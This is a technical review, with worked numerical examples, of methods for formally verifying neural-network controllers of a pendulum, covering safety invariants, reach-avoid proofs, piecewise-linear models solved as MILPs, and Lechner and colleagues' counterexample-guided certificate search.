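Even one unsavable state in the initial region makes a proof impossible. If the worked pendulum had a 3 N·m motor, the initial region of Sotoudeh and Thakur would contain many such states, including a rod at rest at 0.35 rad, where gravity exerts a torque of 3.36 N·m. The search that Lechner and colleagues use would not identify this mistake, because it retrains its candidate until time runs out and then returns "Unsafe", as it would for a bad policy or a search that needed another hour. The highest savable speed falls as the angle grows, so a box can be checked quickly by testing only the corner with the largest outward angle and speed.

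An initial set can also include unsavable states if its definition omits speed. Mazouz and colleagues define their pendulum's initial set only by a range of angles. If it includes every speed in the safe set, some starts move outwards at 1 rad/s. Mazouz and colleagues trained on data from the Gym pendulum described earlier, whose motor is limited to 2 N·m. In continuous time, that motor can stop a rod that starts at π/36 rad before it reaches π/15 rad only if its initial outward speed is 0.96 rad/s or less. The fastest starts are therefore borderline at best, and a reader who wants to reproduce the result needs to know whether the initial set includes them.

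Speed limits cause a different problem, because a rod has to move to recover. Suppose the worked pendulum starts at the corner of the initial region of Sotoudeh and Thakur under the two-unit policy. The rod leans out to 0.37 rad, then swings back. On the seventh step it is at 0.28 rad and moving inwards at 0.502 rad/s, which breaks the limit of 0.5. A verifier would correctly report a violation, although the rod is returning to upright and settles there. A slightly gentler policy would pass, so the speed limit is in effect a test of how gently the policy brings the rod back.

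For swing-up, a low speed limit can make the task impossible. Take a one-metre pendulum whose motor supplies 0.4 times gravity's largest torque, the ratio in the swing-up task of Long and colleagues. On the way up, the rod has to cross a range of angles where gravity is stronger than the motor, and it must enter that range at 4.2 rad/s or more to get through. With a limit of 4 rad/s, no policy could succeed. A limit can also be too high to be useful. The simulator that Lechner and colleagues describe cuts the angular velocity off at 8 rad/s, so every policy would satisfy a limit above 8, and proving that one did would show nothing about that policy in particular. Their limit of 2 rad/s is below the cutoff, so the simulator does not guarantee it.

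Kong and colleagues want their pendulum to avoid full rotations. If the model resets the angle after each turn, a rod that has gone round once is in the same state as one that hasn't, so no unsafe region defined by angle and velocity can separate the two. The model has to keep a running total of the angle or include the number of turns as an extra state variable. Resetting also makes the angle jump at the hanging position. For example, a rod at 3.13 rad moving at 1 rad/s is at −3.10 rad one step later, and the certificate has to satisfy its conditions across that jump.

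Tests that stop at 0.5 or 0.9 rad never reach the seam, as long as the rod can't jump over the unsafe region in one step. At 8 rad/s, a rod moves 0.4 rad in 0.05 s. The unsafe region of Lechner and colleagues runs from 0.9 rad round to −0.9 rad, a width of about 4.5 rad, so no step can clear it. If only the band from 0.9 to 1.1 rad were unsafe, a fast rod could land beyond it, and the run would count as safe in the stepped model.

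A solver usually checks a certificate only on a bounded set of states, called the domain. If a trajectory can leave the domain without entering the unsafe region, the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by counting everything outside the safe set as unsafe, as do Mazouz and colleagues. Kong and colleagues put the safe set strictly inside the domain and count the band between them as unsafe. This works because their pendulum moves in continuous time, so it has to cross the band to leave the domain. With discrete steps, the band would have to be wider than the longest step.

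Nazeri and colleagues send every state outside their grid to one absorbing region, which the model can never leave, so a rod that goes off the grid can no longer reach its goal. A cell should count as unsafe if any of it touches the unsafe set, as in their definition, but as part of the goal only if all of it lies in the goal. The paper describes the goal that way in words, but its formula also admits cells that only touch it. This makes no difference if the edges of the goal follow the grid lines, but otherwise the model could count the rod as having reached the goal while it is still outside.

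### Reaching a goal while avoiding the unsafe region

The last two tests in the table check a different kind of claim from the other tests with an unsafe region. A policy that holds the rod at 0.3 rad forever, with a steady torque of −2.9 N·m, satisfies the claim that the rod never enters an unsafe region beyond 0.5 rad.

Under the definition that Kong and colleagues use, a reach-avoid claim holds if the state is in the goal set at some time t and has not been in the unsafe set at any time up to t. The policy that holds the rod at 0.3 rad fails this test if the goal is near upright, because it never reaches the goal. However, the claim does not cover what happens after the state reaches the goal, so the rod may fall immediately afterwards.

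A goal set for balancing needs a speed limit as well as an angle limit. If the goal is any state within 0.05 rad of upright, at any speed, then a rod that swings through upright at 4 rad/s has reached the goal. But it will still fail, because a 15 N·m motor can stop a rod passing upright at 3.55 rad/s at most before it reaches 0.5 rad on the other side.

Even then, the proof needs more if the rod is supposed to stay up. One option is to put the goal inside a positive invariant for the policy that takes over on arrival, such as the ellipse for the two-unit policy. The invariant then covers everything after arrival, where the reach-avoid proof stops. Another option is to add staying in the goal to the specification, as an earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues did. Kong and colleagues' own method doesn't check what happens after arrival, so they removed that part of the earlier method to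 compare the two fairly.

Nazeri and colleagues also allow a deadline of h steps for the rod to reach the goal. Their method constructs a policy to meet the specification instead of checking an already trained one. If the start, goal and deadline are incompatible, the guaranteed probability is low, but a coarse grid can also make it low.

### The disc left out around upright

Stability proofs can also have a gap in the middle of the domain, because some checks leave out a small disc around the upright position. Long and colleagues, for example, leave out a disc of radius 0.05.

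If V falls everywhere outside the disc, every trajectory in the certified set eventually enters the disc. Nobody has checked the policy inside the disc, so what happens next is unknown. Suppose a trained network has a fault at upright and applies the full 15 N·m to a rod at rest. One step later the rod is still at angle zero but moves at 0.75 rad/s. At this state, the V used with the two-unit policy equals 0.56, almost twice the ellipse's limit of 0.2975. The rod has left the certified set, so leaving the disc unchecked undermines the proof of safety as well as that of stability.

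Repairing the safety proof takes one more check, that every state in the disc steps to a state in the certified set. This is easier for a solver than the original condition, in which the required decrease shrinks to zero at the upright position. The two-unit policy passes comfortably, since V is at most 0.028 inside the disc and lower still after one step.

The disc reaches only 0.05 rad (about three degrees) from upright, but the smallest ellipse of constant V that contains it reaches 0.15 rad (nearly nine degrees). If all we know about the disc is that no step from it leaves that ellipse, even the repaired proof guarantees only that the rod ends up within nine degrees of upright.

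A reach-avoid proof can skip the same states without leaving a gap. Kong and colleagues don't require their certificate to decrease inside the goal set, because their claim is already settled once the rod gets there. A proof that the rod never enters the unsafe region doesn't need to skip any states. Lechner and colleagues check that no step leads out of the invariant, and this doesn't become harder to confirm near upright, where the next state is normally well inside the set.

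## Replacing the sine with straight-line pieces

Lechner and colleagues chose a piecewise-linear pendulum so that each check of a certificate would be a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which the commercial optimiser Gurobi can solve. A MILP is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear expression, subject to linear equations and inequalities, when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The solver checks each condition of a certificate by searching for a state that violates it. If no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere in the domain. A MILP cannot contain a sine, but it can represent a piecewise-linear function by using whole-number variables to select which straight line applies.

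### Building the model

For the worked pendulum, we divide the range from −π/2 to π/2 into eight pieces, each π/8 (0.393 rad) wide. On each piece, we replace the sine with the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The table gives the lines for positive angles. For negative angles, the slopes are the same and the constants change sign.

| Angle, rad | Replacement for sin θ | Largest error |
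|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.393 | 0.974θ | 0.0038 |
| 0.393 to 0.785 | 0.826θ + 0.058 | 0.0107 |
| 0.785 to 1.178 | 0.552θ + 0.274 | 0.0160 |
| 1.178 to 1.571 | 0.194θ + 0.696 | 0.0188 |

If s(θ) stands for the joined-up lines, the formula for the next angle stays the same and the next velocity is

ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + 0.05 (9.81 s(θₖ) + uₖ)

A line through both ends of a curve on a piece of width h differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. The second derivative of the sine is −sin θ, which is at most 1 in size, so the error is at most h²/8 = 0.019. This adds an error of at most 0.19 rad/s² to the acceleration and 0.0095 rad/s to the velocity after one step. The error is close to the bound on the outermost piece and about a fifth as large near upright, where the sine is almost straight.

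The lines also always understate the effect of gravity, so the model's rod falls slightly too slowly. Between 0 and π/2 the sine bends downwards, so each line lies below it, and for negative angles each line lies above it. As a percentage, the shortfall is largest at upright, where it is 2.6 percent and small deviations grow at 3.09 per second instead of 3.13. A proof about this model therefore applies to a pendulum that is slightly easier to hold up than the real one. A later section covers whether the proof still holds for the real pendulum.

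More pieces shrink the error quickly, as the next table shows for the worked pendulum.

| Pieces | Largest error in the sine | Velocity error per step, rad/s | Growth rate at upright, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 2.97 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.0092 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 | 3.12 |

Lechner and colleagues use the coarsest of these, a zigzag that rises in a straight line from −1 at −π/2 to 1 at π/2 and falls back in another straight line over the rest of the circle. Their unsafe region begins at 0.9 rad, well before the first corner, so the replacement for the sine is 2θ/π at every safe state. Without its controller, their pendulum is therefore linear in the part of the plane that a certificate has to cover, and all the corners there come from the policy and the torque limit.

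The eight-piece model only covers angles up to the horizontal, ±π/2. A MILP built from it has no solutions at larger angles, so it cannot produce a counterexample there. The certified set must therefore lie within ±π/2.

### Writing the pieces for a solver

Each piece i has a slope pᵢ, a constant qᵢ, and two ends, aᵢ and bᵢ. Give it a binary variable dᵢ, which is 1 if the angle is on that piece and 0 if it is not. With s as the stand-in for sin θ, the constraints are

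d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈ = 1

aᵢ − M(1 − dᵢ) ≤ θ ≤ bᵢ + M(1 − dᵢ)

−M(1 − dᵢ) ≤ s − pᵢθ − qᵢ ≤ M(1 − dᵢ)

where M is a fixed number. Take the piece from 0.393 to 0.785 rad. If its variable is 1, the terms with M vanish, the angle has to lie in that range, and s has to equal 0.826θ + 0.058. If its variable is 0, the same constraints are loosened by M and no longer restrict anything. The first line ensures that exactly one piece applies.

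M has to be large enough to switch off the unused pieces at every angle in the model. Here the angle constraints need 2.75 and the constraints on s need 1.4, so M = 3 is enough. If M is too small, it could rule out real states, and the solver might then miss a counterexample. A much larger M is also a problem, because solvers accept a binary variable that is only close to a whole number, commonly within 0.00001. With M at one million, that tolerance would let s be wrong by 10.

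A ReLU unit needs one binary variable. Let z be its input, y its output, and L and U bounds such that L ≤ z ≤ U, with L negative and U positive. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

where a is 0 or 1. With a = 1 they leave only y = z, and with a = 0 only y = 0, which is exactly what the unit computes.

The bounds L and U come from the region of states being checked. In the two-unit policy, the first unit's input is −20θ − 6ω + 15. If θ stays within ±0.5 and ω within ±2, this input lies between L = −7 and U = 37. Inside the ellipse used to prove the policy safe, the input lies between 11.5 and 18.5, so the unit is always on and the solver can treat it as y = z with no binary variable. Lechner and colleagues note that the encoding works only if every unit has such bounds. A bounded set of states provides them if the weights are also bounded, a condition that matters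 because their policies draw some or all of their weights at random.

The solver can now check in one query whether any state in the proposed invariant has a successor outside it. In the pendulum test, the policy has 16 hidden units and the certificate network has 12. The query includes the certificate network twice, once for the current state and once for the next, so with the eight-piece sine it has 8 + 16 + 12 + 12 = 48 binary variables.

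### How many regions there are

The 16 hidden units of the policy sit in one layer, so each switches along a straight line in the plane of states. Sixteen lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 regions. The piecewise-linear sine has seven breakpoints, but the one at zero changes nothing because the pieces on either side have the same slope. The other six add parallel lines, one at each angle. Each line cuts at most 17 of the existing regions in two, so the total is at most 137 + 6 × 17 = 239. If the simulator also limits the network's torque to ±15 N·m, each region can split into three.

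Sotoudeh and Thakur's model has no such extra lines. Its next state is a single linear function of the current state and the torque, plus a constant, so all the regions come from the network. They also replaced the network's smooth tanh units with a piecewise-linear version.

The number of regions gives a better idea of the solver's work than the number of binary variables. Because only one of the eight piece variables can be 1, the 48 variables can be set in about nine trillion ways, but most of these settings switch units on and off in combinations that no state produces. Adding the certificate's 12 lines for the current state gives at most 610 regions, and its 12 units for the next state can divide each of those into at most 79, for a total of at most 48,190. Instead of listing them all, the solver temporarily allows the binary variables to be fractions, which leaves an ordinary linear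 program. If that program has no solution, the solver discards every combination the program covers in one step.

### Pendulums between elastic walls

Other pendulums are piecewise linear because of what surrounds them. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems*, place a pendulum between springy walls. They replace sin θ with θ, which overstates gravity by less than 0.4 percent within their angle limit of 0.15 rad. The corners in this model are the angles at which the rod touches a spring. With a one-metre rod of mass 1 kg, the matrices that they print correspond to

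| Angle, rad | Contact | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.12 | Both left springs | 10θ − 300(θ + 0.1) − 300(θ + 0.12) + u |
| −0.12 to −0.1 | One left spring | 10θ − 300(θ + 0.1) + u |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | None | 10θ + u |
| Above 0.1 | Right spring | 10θ − 500(θ − 0.1) + u |

The motor is limited to 4 N·m and the speed to 1 rad/s. At 0.15 rad the right spring pushes back with 25 N·m, which easily stops the rod from falling. The pendulum is hard to control because the rod comes back fast, and the time step of 0.05 s makes this much worse. If the rod reaches the right wall at 0.5 rad/s with the motor off, a frictionless spring would return it at 0.5 rad/s, but under the printed matrices it leaves the wall four steps later at 2.5 rad/s. A rod at rest at 0.15 rad satisfies both limits, but no controller can keep it within them, because after two steps it is moving at 1.95 rad/s or more even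 if the motor opposes the return with full torque.

He and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to supply the torque and another to estimate the future cost from each state. Computing the exact cost function for comparison took 9.6 hours. In simulation the policy brought the rod upright from difficult starts, but one run exceeded the limits by about 5 percent. Retraining with limits 10 percent tighter removed the violation.

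They then used MILPs to check the policy over a whole region. The estimated cost served as the Lyapunov function, but it failed to decrease at some states near upright. They still proved that every trajectory from the outer region reaches a neighbourhood of upright in a finite number of steps. A further check using states three steps ahead enlarged the proved region, although it was still smaller than it could be, judging by the simulations. They attributed this mainly to the simple shape they had chosen for the region.

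Extra cases add up quickly in model predictive control, which has to choose a piece for every step it plans ahead. For the same pendulum, He and colleagues needed 28 binary variables each time the controller acted when it planned eight steps ahead. Planning one step ahead and using the learned cost for the rest required 20, or 7 with a simpler formula for the cost.

A trained policy can do badly on this system from starts where safety is barely possible. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests three controllers from 551 starts close to the boundary of a set from which some controller can keep the rod within its limits. A network trained to copy model predictive control kept the rod within them from 64 percent of the starts, a linear-quadratic regulator from 57 percent, and a policy trained by approximate dynamic programming from 37 percent. The paper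 then adds safety filters, which replace a proposed torque with the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition. A filter based on an ordinary learned barrier function hardly helped, and the rates were 64, 57 and 40 percent. The best filter included a margin for errors in the learned function and kept all three controllers safe from every start. These results come from 50-step simulations. The accompanying theorem gives a guarantee only if the learned function's error is below a known bound throughout the region.

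The walls, like the pendulums, differ between papers. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) uses one wall with a stiffness of 100 N/m. Its policy is a ReLU network trained on 1,354 torques from a model predictive controller. The network's final bias is then adjusted so that the torque at upright is exactly zero. Without this adjustment, upright would not be a rest point, and no Lyapunov function could prove convergence to it. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) trains its network on the same number of samples and specifies that the predictive controller plans ten steps ahead with a torque of at most 4 N·m.

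*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) uses a wall with a stiffness of only 2 N/m. The torque from gravity grows by 10 N·m for each radian of lean, so the wall slows a fall but cannot stop it. The time step is 0.001 s, short enough that the wall adds almost no energy. The paper simulates two safety filters, and both kept the rod within its limits.

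The cart-pole also has a version with walls. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes the contact without binary variables, using the rule that either the gap or the contact force must be zero. A ReLU unit can be described by a similar rule, so one set of conditions covers both the walls and the policy. For a network with two layers of 10 units, the method took 1.7 seconds to find a Lyapunov function that proves convergence from every state of the linearised model.

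### Pieces fitted to data

Straight-line pieces can also approximate a system whose equation is unknown. In *A Piecewise Learning Framework for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, Farsi, Li and colleagues (2022) divide the pendulum's states into a grid and fit a linear formula with a constant term to the measurements in each cell. Pieces that join points on a known sine always meet, but formulas fitted in neighbouring cells may disagree at their shared border, giving one state two possible successors. To avoid this, they suggest inserting thin triangular pieces that join the formulas.

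The bound on the error has two parts. The first is the largest mismatch at any sample, plus an allowance for measurement error. The second covers the gaps between samples. It is the radius of the largest gap multiplied by the sum of the maximum rates of change of the true system and the fitted model. The user has to supply the true system's maximum rate in advance.

This requires a lot of data. Suppose we knew only that the worked pendulum's acceleration changes by at most 9.81 rad/s² per radian. Even with perfect measurements and no gaps in the torques tried, a gap of radius 0.01 rad in the sampled angles would add about 0.19 rad/s² to the bound. That is as much as the whole error of the eight-piece model, which can use pieces nearly 0.4 rad wide because the curvature of the sine is known.

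To check stability, Farsi and colleagues use one binary variable per piece for each step they look ahead. Their encoding gives every piece its own copy of the state and forces the copy to zero when the piece is not in use, so it needs no big-M constant. They allow for the error by having the solver find the worst disturbance within the bound. The region they certified was considerably larger than published regions for the same pendulum, including one from a neural Lyapunov function. But the controllers were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the piecewise model.

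### Whether the straight lines make the problem harder

Lechner and colleagues write that their piecewise-linear pendulum, "even with a trained policy, is highly unstable". This instability makes the rod hard to balance, but it doesn't show that the straight lines make a certificate harder to check.

The straight-line pieces mainly make the problem easier for the solver. The sine, the policy and the certificate all fit into one MILP, whose answer is exact for the piecewise-linear model, apart from rounding. Lechner and colleagues name two alternatives, both of which they describe as less scalable than MILP. Reluplex, a method for ReLU networks, needs no bounds on the units but still requires linear dynamics on each piece. A solver for nonlinear formulas, such as dReal, accepts a sine and can represent each binary variable as a real number x that satisfies x(x − 1) = 0.

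On a system this small, the sine can be handled directly. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024) used a solver of the second kind on two controllers for a sine pendulum, derived from networks of 50 and 100 units. The two controllers' plots looked similar, but the solver verified only the one from the 100-unit network, and the other did not stabilise the rod. Davydov divided the states of a sine pendulum into a grid of 16 by 16 boxes and certified that any two trajectories approach each other, also without replacing the sine. The motor in that pendulum can supply four times gravity's largest torque, which makes the task easier. The reasons to use straight-line pieces are therefore speed and larger networks, but Lechner and colleagues didn't run their method on the sine version to measure the gain.

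The piecewise-linear pendulum gives the solver more regions to rule out than a fully linear one, up to 256 instead of 137 in the worked example. The corners between pieces also affect methods that need the derivative of the dynamics, because it doesn't exist there. Davydov's method is one of these, and his network uses smooth units. Corners don't affect checks that only compare a function's value at one step with its value at the next, as MILP checks do.

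More seriously, one certificate has to work on every piece. On the worked pendulum between 0.393 and 0.785 rad, the eight-piece model with the two-unit policy follows a formula whose rest point is at 0.048 rad, outside the piece. If a solver applied that formula to the whole plane, the function V from the two-unit proof would fail at upright, where the formula would move the rod away from vertical. If the solver applies each formula only on its own piece, V still falls by at least 25 percent per step within the ellipse.

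Some systems are stable even though no single quadratic function decreases on every piece. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* therefore also uses a richer kind of function, a quadratic in the current and next states together, which Farsi and colleagues adopt. The next state follows a different formula on each piece, so this function does too, but the search still has to find only one matrix. However, the solver has to follow the system for two steps, with a new set of binary variables for each.

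The straight lines made Lechner and colleagues' pendulum easier to balance. With the missing time step restored to their equation and the motor off, a small deviation grows by 17 percent per step, compared with 21 percent with the sine. The sine would also lower the largest angle at which their motor can hold the rod from 1.0 to 0.69 rad, which is inside the region they count as safe. In continuous time, the highest outward speed that the motor can stop from π/6 rad would fall from 1.4 to about 0.6 rad/s. The straight lines' weaker gravity cannot be the cause of the instability they report, which is a property of the closed loop.

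## Finding a certificate that holds for all time

A safe positive invariant S, which proves the pendulum safe for all time, must meet three conditions. A solver can check each one by searching for a state that violates it. To write these searches, we follow Lechner and colleagues and describe S by a function g that is zero or positive on S and negative elsewhere. As before, x⁺ is the state one step after x.

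| Condition | Counterexample to search for |
|---|---|
| Start: S contains the initial region X₀ | x in X₀ with g(x) < 0 |
| Closure: no step leads out of S | x with g(x) ≥ 0 and g(x⁺) < 0 |
| Avoidance: S misses the unsafe region Xᵤ | x in Xᵤ with g(x) ≥ 0 |

The closure search is usually the hardest of these because it involves the policy, the dynamics and two copies of g, whereas the start and avoidance searches involve only g and a fixed region.

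### A disc that fails and an ellipse that works

This example uses the worked pendulum with the policy u = −20θ − 6ω. The initial region is the box that Sotoudeh and Thakur use, with θ and ω both within ±0.35, and every angle beyond ±0.5 rad is unsafe. We omit their speed limit, which this policy can exceed.

The disc θ² + ω² ≤ 0.25 fails closure, although it contains the initial box and no unsafe state. Its radius of 0.5 keeps it clear of the unsafe states, and the corners of the box are inside it because 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. A rod at rest at 0.5 rad is also in the disc. The motor pushes it back with 10 N·m while gravity pulls it outwards with 4.70 N·m, so one step later the rod is still at 0.5 rad but moving inwards at 0.26 rad/s. The sum of squares is then 0.32, which is outside the disc. The rod is moving back towards upright, so the problem is the choice of disc, not the policy. Any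 invariant that contains the resting rod must also contain the same rod moving inwards at 0.26 rad/s.

An ellipse can make room for such states. Let

V(θ, ω) = 26.67θ² + 3.14θω + 2.31ω²

and let S be the set where V ≤ 6.4, so that g = 6.4 − V. The coefficients come from asking V to fall by θ² + ω² on every step of the linearised pendulum. That requirement gives three linear equations for the three coefficients, and the values above are the solution, rounded.

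V is below 6.4 everywhere on the initial box. Its largest value there occurs at a corner. At (0.35, 0.35) it is 0.1225 × (26.67 + 3.14 + 2.31) = 3.93, and at (0.35, −0.35) it is 3.17. The other two corners have the same two values.

S avoids the unsafe states. At a given angle θ, V is smallest when ω = −0.68θ, where it equals 25.60θ². Every state in S therefore satisfies 25.60θ² ≤ 6.4, which keeps the angle within 0.49997 rad. Raising the level from 6.4 to 6.41 would bring unsafe states into S.

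*Torque.* The calculation below assumes that the motor delivers whatever the policy asks for. The largest torque anywhere in S is

√(6.4 × (20² × 2.31 − 20 × 6 × 3.14 + 6² × 26.67) / (26.67 × 2.31 − 1.57²)) = 12.77 N·m

which is under the limit of 15 N·m. The two-unit ReLU network from the start of the report agrees with this linear policy whenever the torque is within the limit, so the proof covers that network as well.

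*Closure for the linearised pendulum.* With sin θ replaced by θ, one step gives

θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω

ω⁺ = −0.5095θ + 0.7ω

Substituting these into V gives

V(x⁺) = 25.67θ² + 3.14θω + 1.31ω²

V(x⁺) is lower than V(x) by θ² + ω², apart from rounding, so no state in S can leave S in one step. A solver maximizing V(x⁺) over the states x in S would return 6.16, for a rod that starts almost at rest at 0.49 rad.

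*Closure for the sine.* The true gravity torque is slightly weaker than the linearised one. This lowers ω⁺ by d = 0.4905(θ − sin θ), which has the same sign as θ and is at most 0.0205 times as large within S. The effect on V(x⁺) is to add

−0.79dθ − 3.39dω + 2.31d²

The term in dθ can only lower V. The other two terms together add less than 0.04(θ² + ω²), so V still falls by at least 0.96(θ² + ω²) on every step. V(x⁺) is at most 6.17, and S is a safe positive invariant for the sine pendulum too.

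The safety proof in an earlier section used a different quadratic function for the same policy. Its ellipse had about a third of the area of this one and included rods at rest only at angles up to 0.17 rad, compared with 0.49 rad here. Because the policy is the same, the whole gain comes from a better choice of V. However, V is now guaranteed to fall by only about 3.6 percent per step instead of 24 percent, which gives a much weaker bound on how quickly the rod settles.

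### How Lechner and colleagues search for an invariant

A trained network's linear formula changes from region to region, so there may be no quadratic function that works. Lechner and colleagues therefore represent the set with a second neural network, which they correct using a solver.

A further difficulty is that their policies are Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. The distributions represent uncertainty about what the network has learned. At every step, the program draws a new set of weights and uses them to compute the torque. If the distributions are Gaussian, any weight can take any value, so there is always a small chance of a badly wrong torque.

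One method restricts each weight to within a distance ε of its mean and rejects any draw outside that interval. The certificate must then hold for every combination of weights in these intervals, even if the worst combination is drawn at every step, which makes the resulting guarantee deterministic.

Letting the weights vary makes the solver's problem nonlinear, because unknown weights are multiplied by unknown inputs. For hidden units, linear bounds can replace these products because a ReLU output y is never negative. If the weight on y has mean 3 and ε is 0.1, its contribution lies between 2.9y and 3.1y. The pendulum's angle and velocity can be negative, which would swap the two bounds, so the encoding splits each into a positive and a negative part. Lechner and colleagues prove that every torque the bounds allow corresponds to some set of weights in the intervals.

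The certificate network g has ordinary fixed weights, and S is the set where its output is zero or positive. The search for it runs as follows:

1. The program draws random states from the initial region and labels them 1, and random states from the unsafe region and labels them 0.
2. Optionally, it also draws states from the whole state space and simulates the closed loop from each for a limited time. It labels a state 0 if the run reaches the unsafe region and 1 if it does not. Lechner and colleagues call this bootstrapping.
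3. It trains g to reproduce the labels.
4. The solver runs the closure search over all states and all permitted weights, and looks for the pair with the largest value of g(x) − g(x⁺), as the worst violation. If it finds none, it runs the start search and then the avoidance search.
5. If any search finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the training data, retrains g and goes back to step 4. If all of them come back empty, S is proved. Otherwise the loop runs until a time limit.

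Counterexamples to start and avoidance are easy to learn from because the correct label is known. A counterexample to closure is a pair of states whose correct labels are unknown. In the disc example, the first state is the rod at rest at 0.5 rad and the second is the same rod moving inwards at 0.26 rad/s. The set cannot contain the first state without the second, so training could either remove the first or add the second.

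The loss function leaves both options open. Write ℓ(g(x), label) for an ordinary classification penalty, which is large when the output of g disagrees with the label. The total loss is

average of ℓ(g(x), label) over labelled states + λ × average of p(x, x⁺) over stored pairs

where λ sets the balance between the two averages, and

p(x, x⁺) = ℓ(g(x), 0) × ℓ(g(x⁺), 1) if g(x) > 0 and g(x⁺) < 0, and 0 otherwise.

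Because p is a product that applies only while the pair is a violation, it disappears as soon as training moves x out of the set or x⁺ into it.

Lechner and colleagues prove that every safe positive invariant has zero loss when ℓ counts wrong labels. Their proof assumes that all labelled states come from the initial or unsafe region, so it does not cover bootstrapping. Suppose the pendulum in the worked example passes upright at 2 rad/s. Under the linear policy it never leans beyond 0.27 rad, so a simulation would label this state 1. But V is 9.24 at this state, which puts it outside the ellipse, so the ellipse would have a positive loss even though it is a valid invariant. Bootstrapping therefore pushes training towards larger sets than a proof needs. It cannot cause a false proof, because every candidate must still pass the solver's check.

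The policy never changes during this loop. To find how much its weights may vary, the program starts with a small ε and raises it until the search fails or runs out of time. Each new search reuses the previous certificate and labelled states, which makes it much faster than starting from scratch.

### The pendulum experiment of 2021

Lechner and colleagues ran this method on a pendulum with m = 0.8, l = 1, g = 9.81 and steps of 0.05 s. With the missing time step restored to their printed equation, the model is

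ωₖ₊₁ = clip₈(ωₖ + 0.05 (14.7 z(θₖ) + 9.375 clip₁(uₖ)))

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + 0.05 ωₖ₊₁

Here z is the paper's zigzag replacement for the sine, and clip_c limits its input to between −c and c. The new angle depends on the new velocity, so a change in torque affects the angle within the same step, whereas on the worked pendulum it takes two steps. The faster response makes it a little easier to keep a rod near the limit from crossing it.

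The initial and unsafe regions are those in the earlier table of published tests. Each policy has 16 hidden units, and the certificate network has 12. In one policy, only the output layer's 16 weights and one constant are random. In another, all 65 weights and constants are random. For each policy, the table compares a single training run without corrections, the full loop with labels from the two regions only, and the full loop with bootstrapping. It gives the largest ε proved safe, in multiples of a weight's standard deviation σ, and the running time in seconds.

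| Random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | None, 2 s | 2σ, 220 s | 2σ, 40 s |
| All layers | None, 2 s | 0.2σ, 1,729 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |

For both policies, the solver found a counterexample to the first guess, and the proof succeeded only after retraining. Evidently, a network can classify sampled states well without being an invariant, even with only two state variables.

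Bootstrapping helped most when all the weights were random, widening the proved intervals more than sevenfold in half the time. It helped less consistently on the other test systems. On an unstable linear system with all weights random, proving the same interval took 96 seconds with bootstrapping and 6 without it. On a collision-avoidance task, only the runs with bootstrapping succeeded. The table gives one time per setting, so we cannot tell how much of any difference is due to chance in training.

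The widths are easier to judge as probabilities. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, about 45 percent of draws for the output-layer policy have all 17 values within 2σ. For the policy with 65 random values, only about one draw in 11,000 has all of them within 1.5σ. A program can still sample such a policy quickly by redrawing only the values that fall outside. But at 0.2σ, each weight is limited to the central 16 percent of its distribution, and the policy is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights. The largest width in the results is 2σ, which may be the largest width tested.

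The paper also suggests using the intervals during training. A reinforcement-learning program could explore with weights drawn only from the proved intervals and move the mean weights back into them after each update, which would keep the policy safe while it learned. The experiments do not test this.

The experiments ran on a virtual machine with four processors. Proving a learned policy with random weights safe for all time was notable in 2021, but the networks were small and some of the searches took many minutes. Later methods still learn from counterexamples but change how the solver checks a candidate.

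### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory cannot jump, so it can leave S only through the boundary. A checker therefore needs to check only whether the motion at boundary states points out of S. When the pendulum moves in discrete steps, interior states must be checked too, because a single step can carry the pendulum from the interior of S to outside it. In the disc example, a rod at rest at 0.49 rad is strictly inside the disc, and one step later it is outside.

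Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact condition of this kind. A ReLU network g divides the state space into regions and has a linear formula w·x + b on each. They prove that S is a positive invariant exactly when

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state of each region that the boundary crosses or runs along, where f(x) is the rate of change of the state. The expression w·f(x) is the rate at which g changes along the motion, so the condition forbids g from falling where it is already zero.

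To see what one such check involves, suppose that g = 0.45 − θ − 0.2ω on one region, and that the boundary crosses it from the state (0.45, 0) to the state (0.25, 1). For the worked pendulum in continuous time with the policy u = −20θ − 6ω,

w·f(x) = −ω − 0.2(9.81 sin θ − 20θ − 6ω)

On the boundary, 0.2ω = 0.45 − θ, so the expression reduces to 0.45 + 3θ − 1.962 sin θ. This rises with θ, so its smallest value on the segment is 0.71, at θ = 0.25 rad. The motion therefore points into S along the whole segment. A full check repeats this for every region on the boundary.

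The function g has no derivative at its corners. According to Ren and colleagues, some earlier methods used an assumed value there without a rigorous justification. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues published an exact method that avoids this assumption but has to check every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. If ten regions meet at one point, there are 1,023 combinations. The new condition requires checking only the individual regions.

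To find the regions that the boundary of S crosses, the algorithm takes one state inside S and one outside and repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from each region to its neighbours across the faces that the boundary cuts. For a pendulum, the boundary is a curve in the plane, so the algorithm follows the curve round. This reaches every relevant region only if the boundary is connected. If S has a hole or a second part, the algorithm finds only the piece of boundary that it started on.

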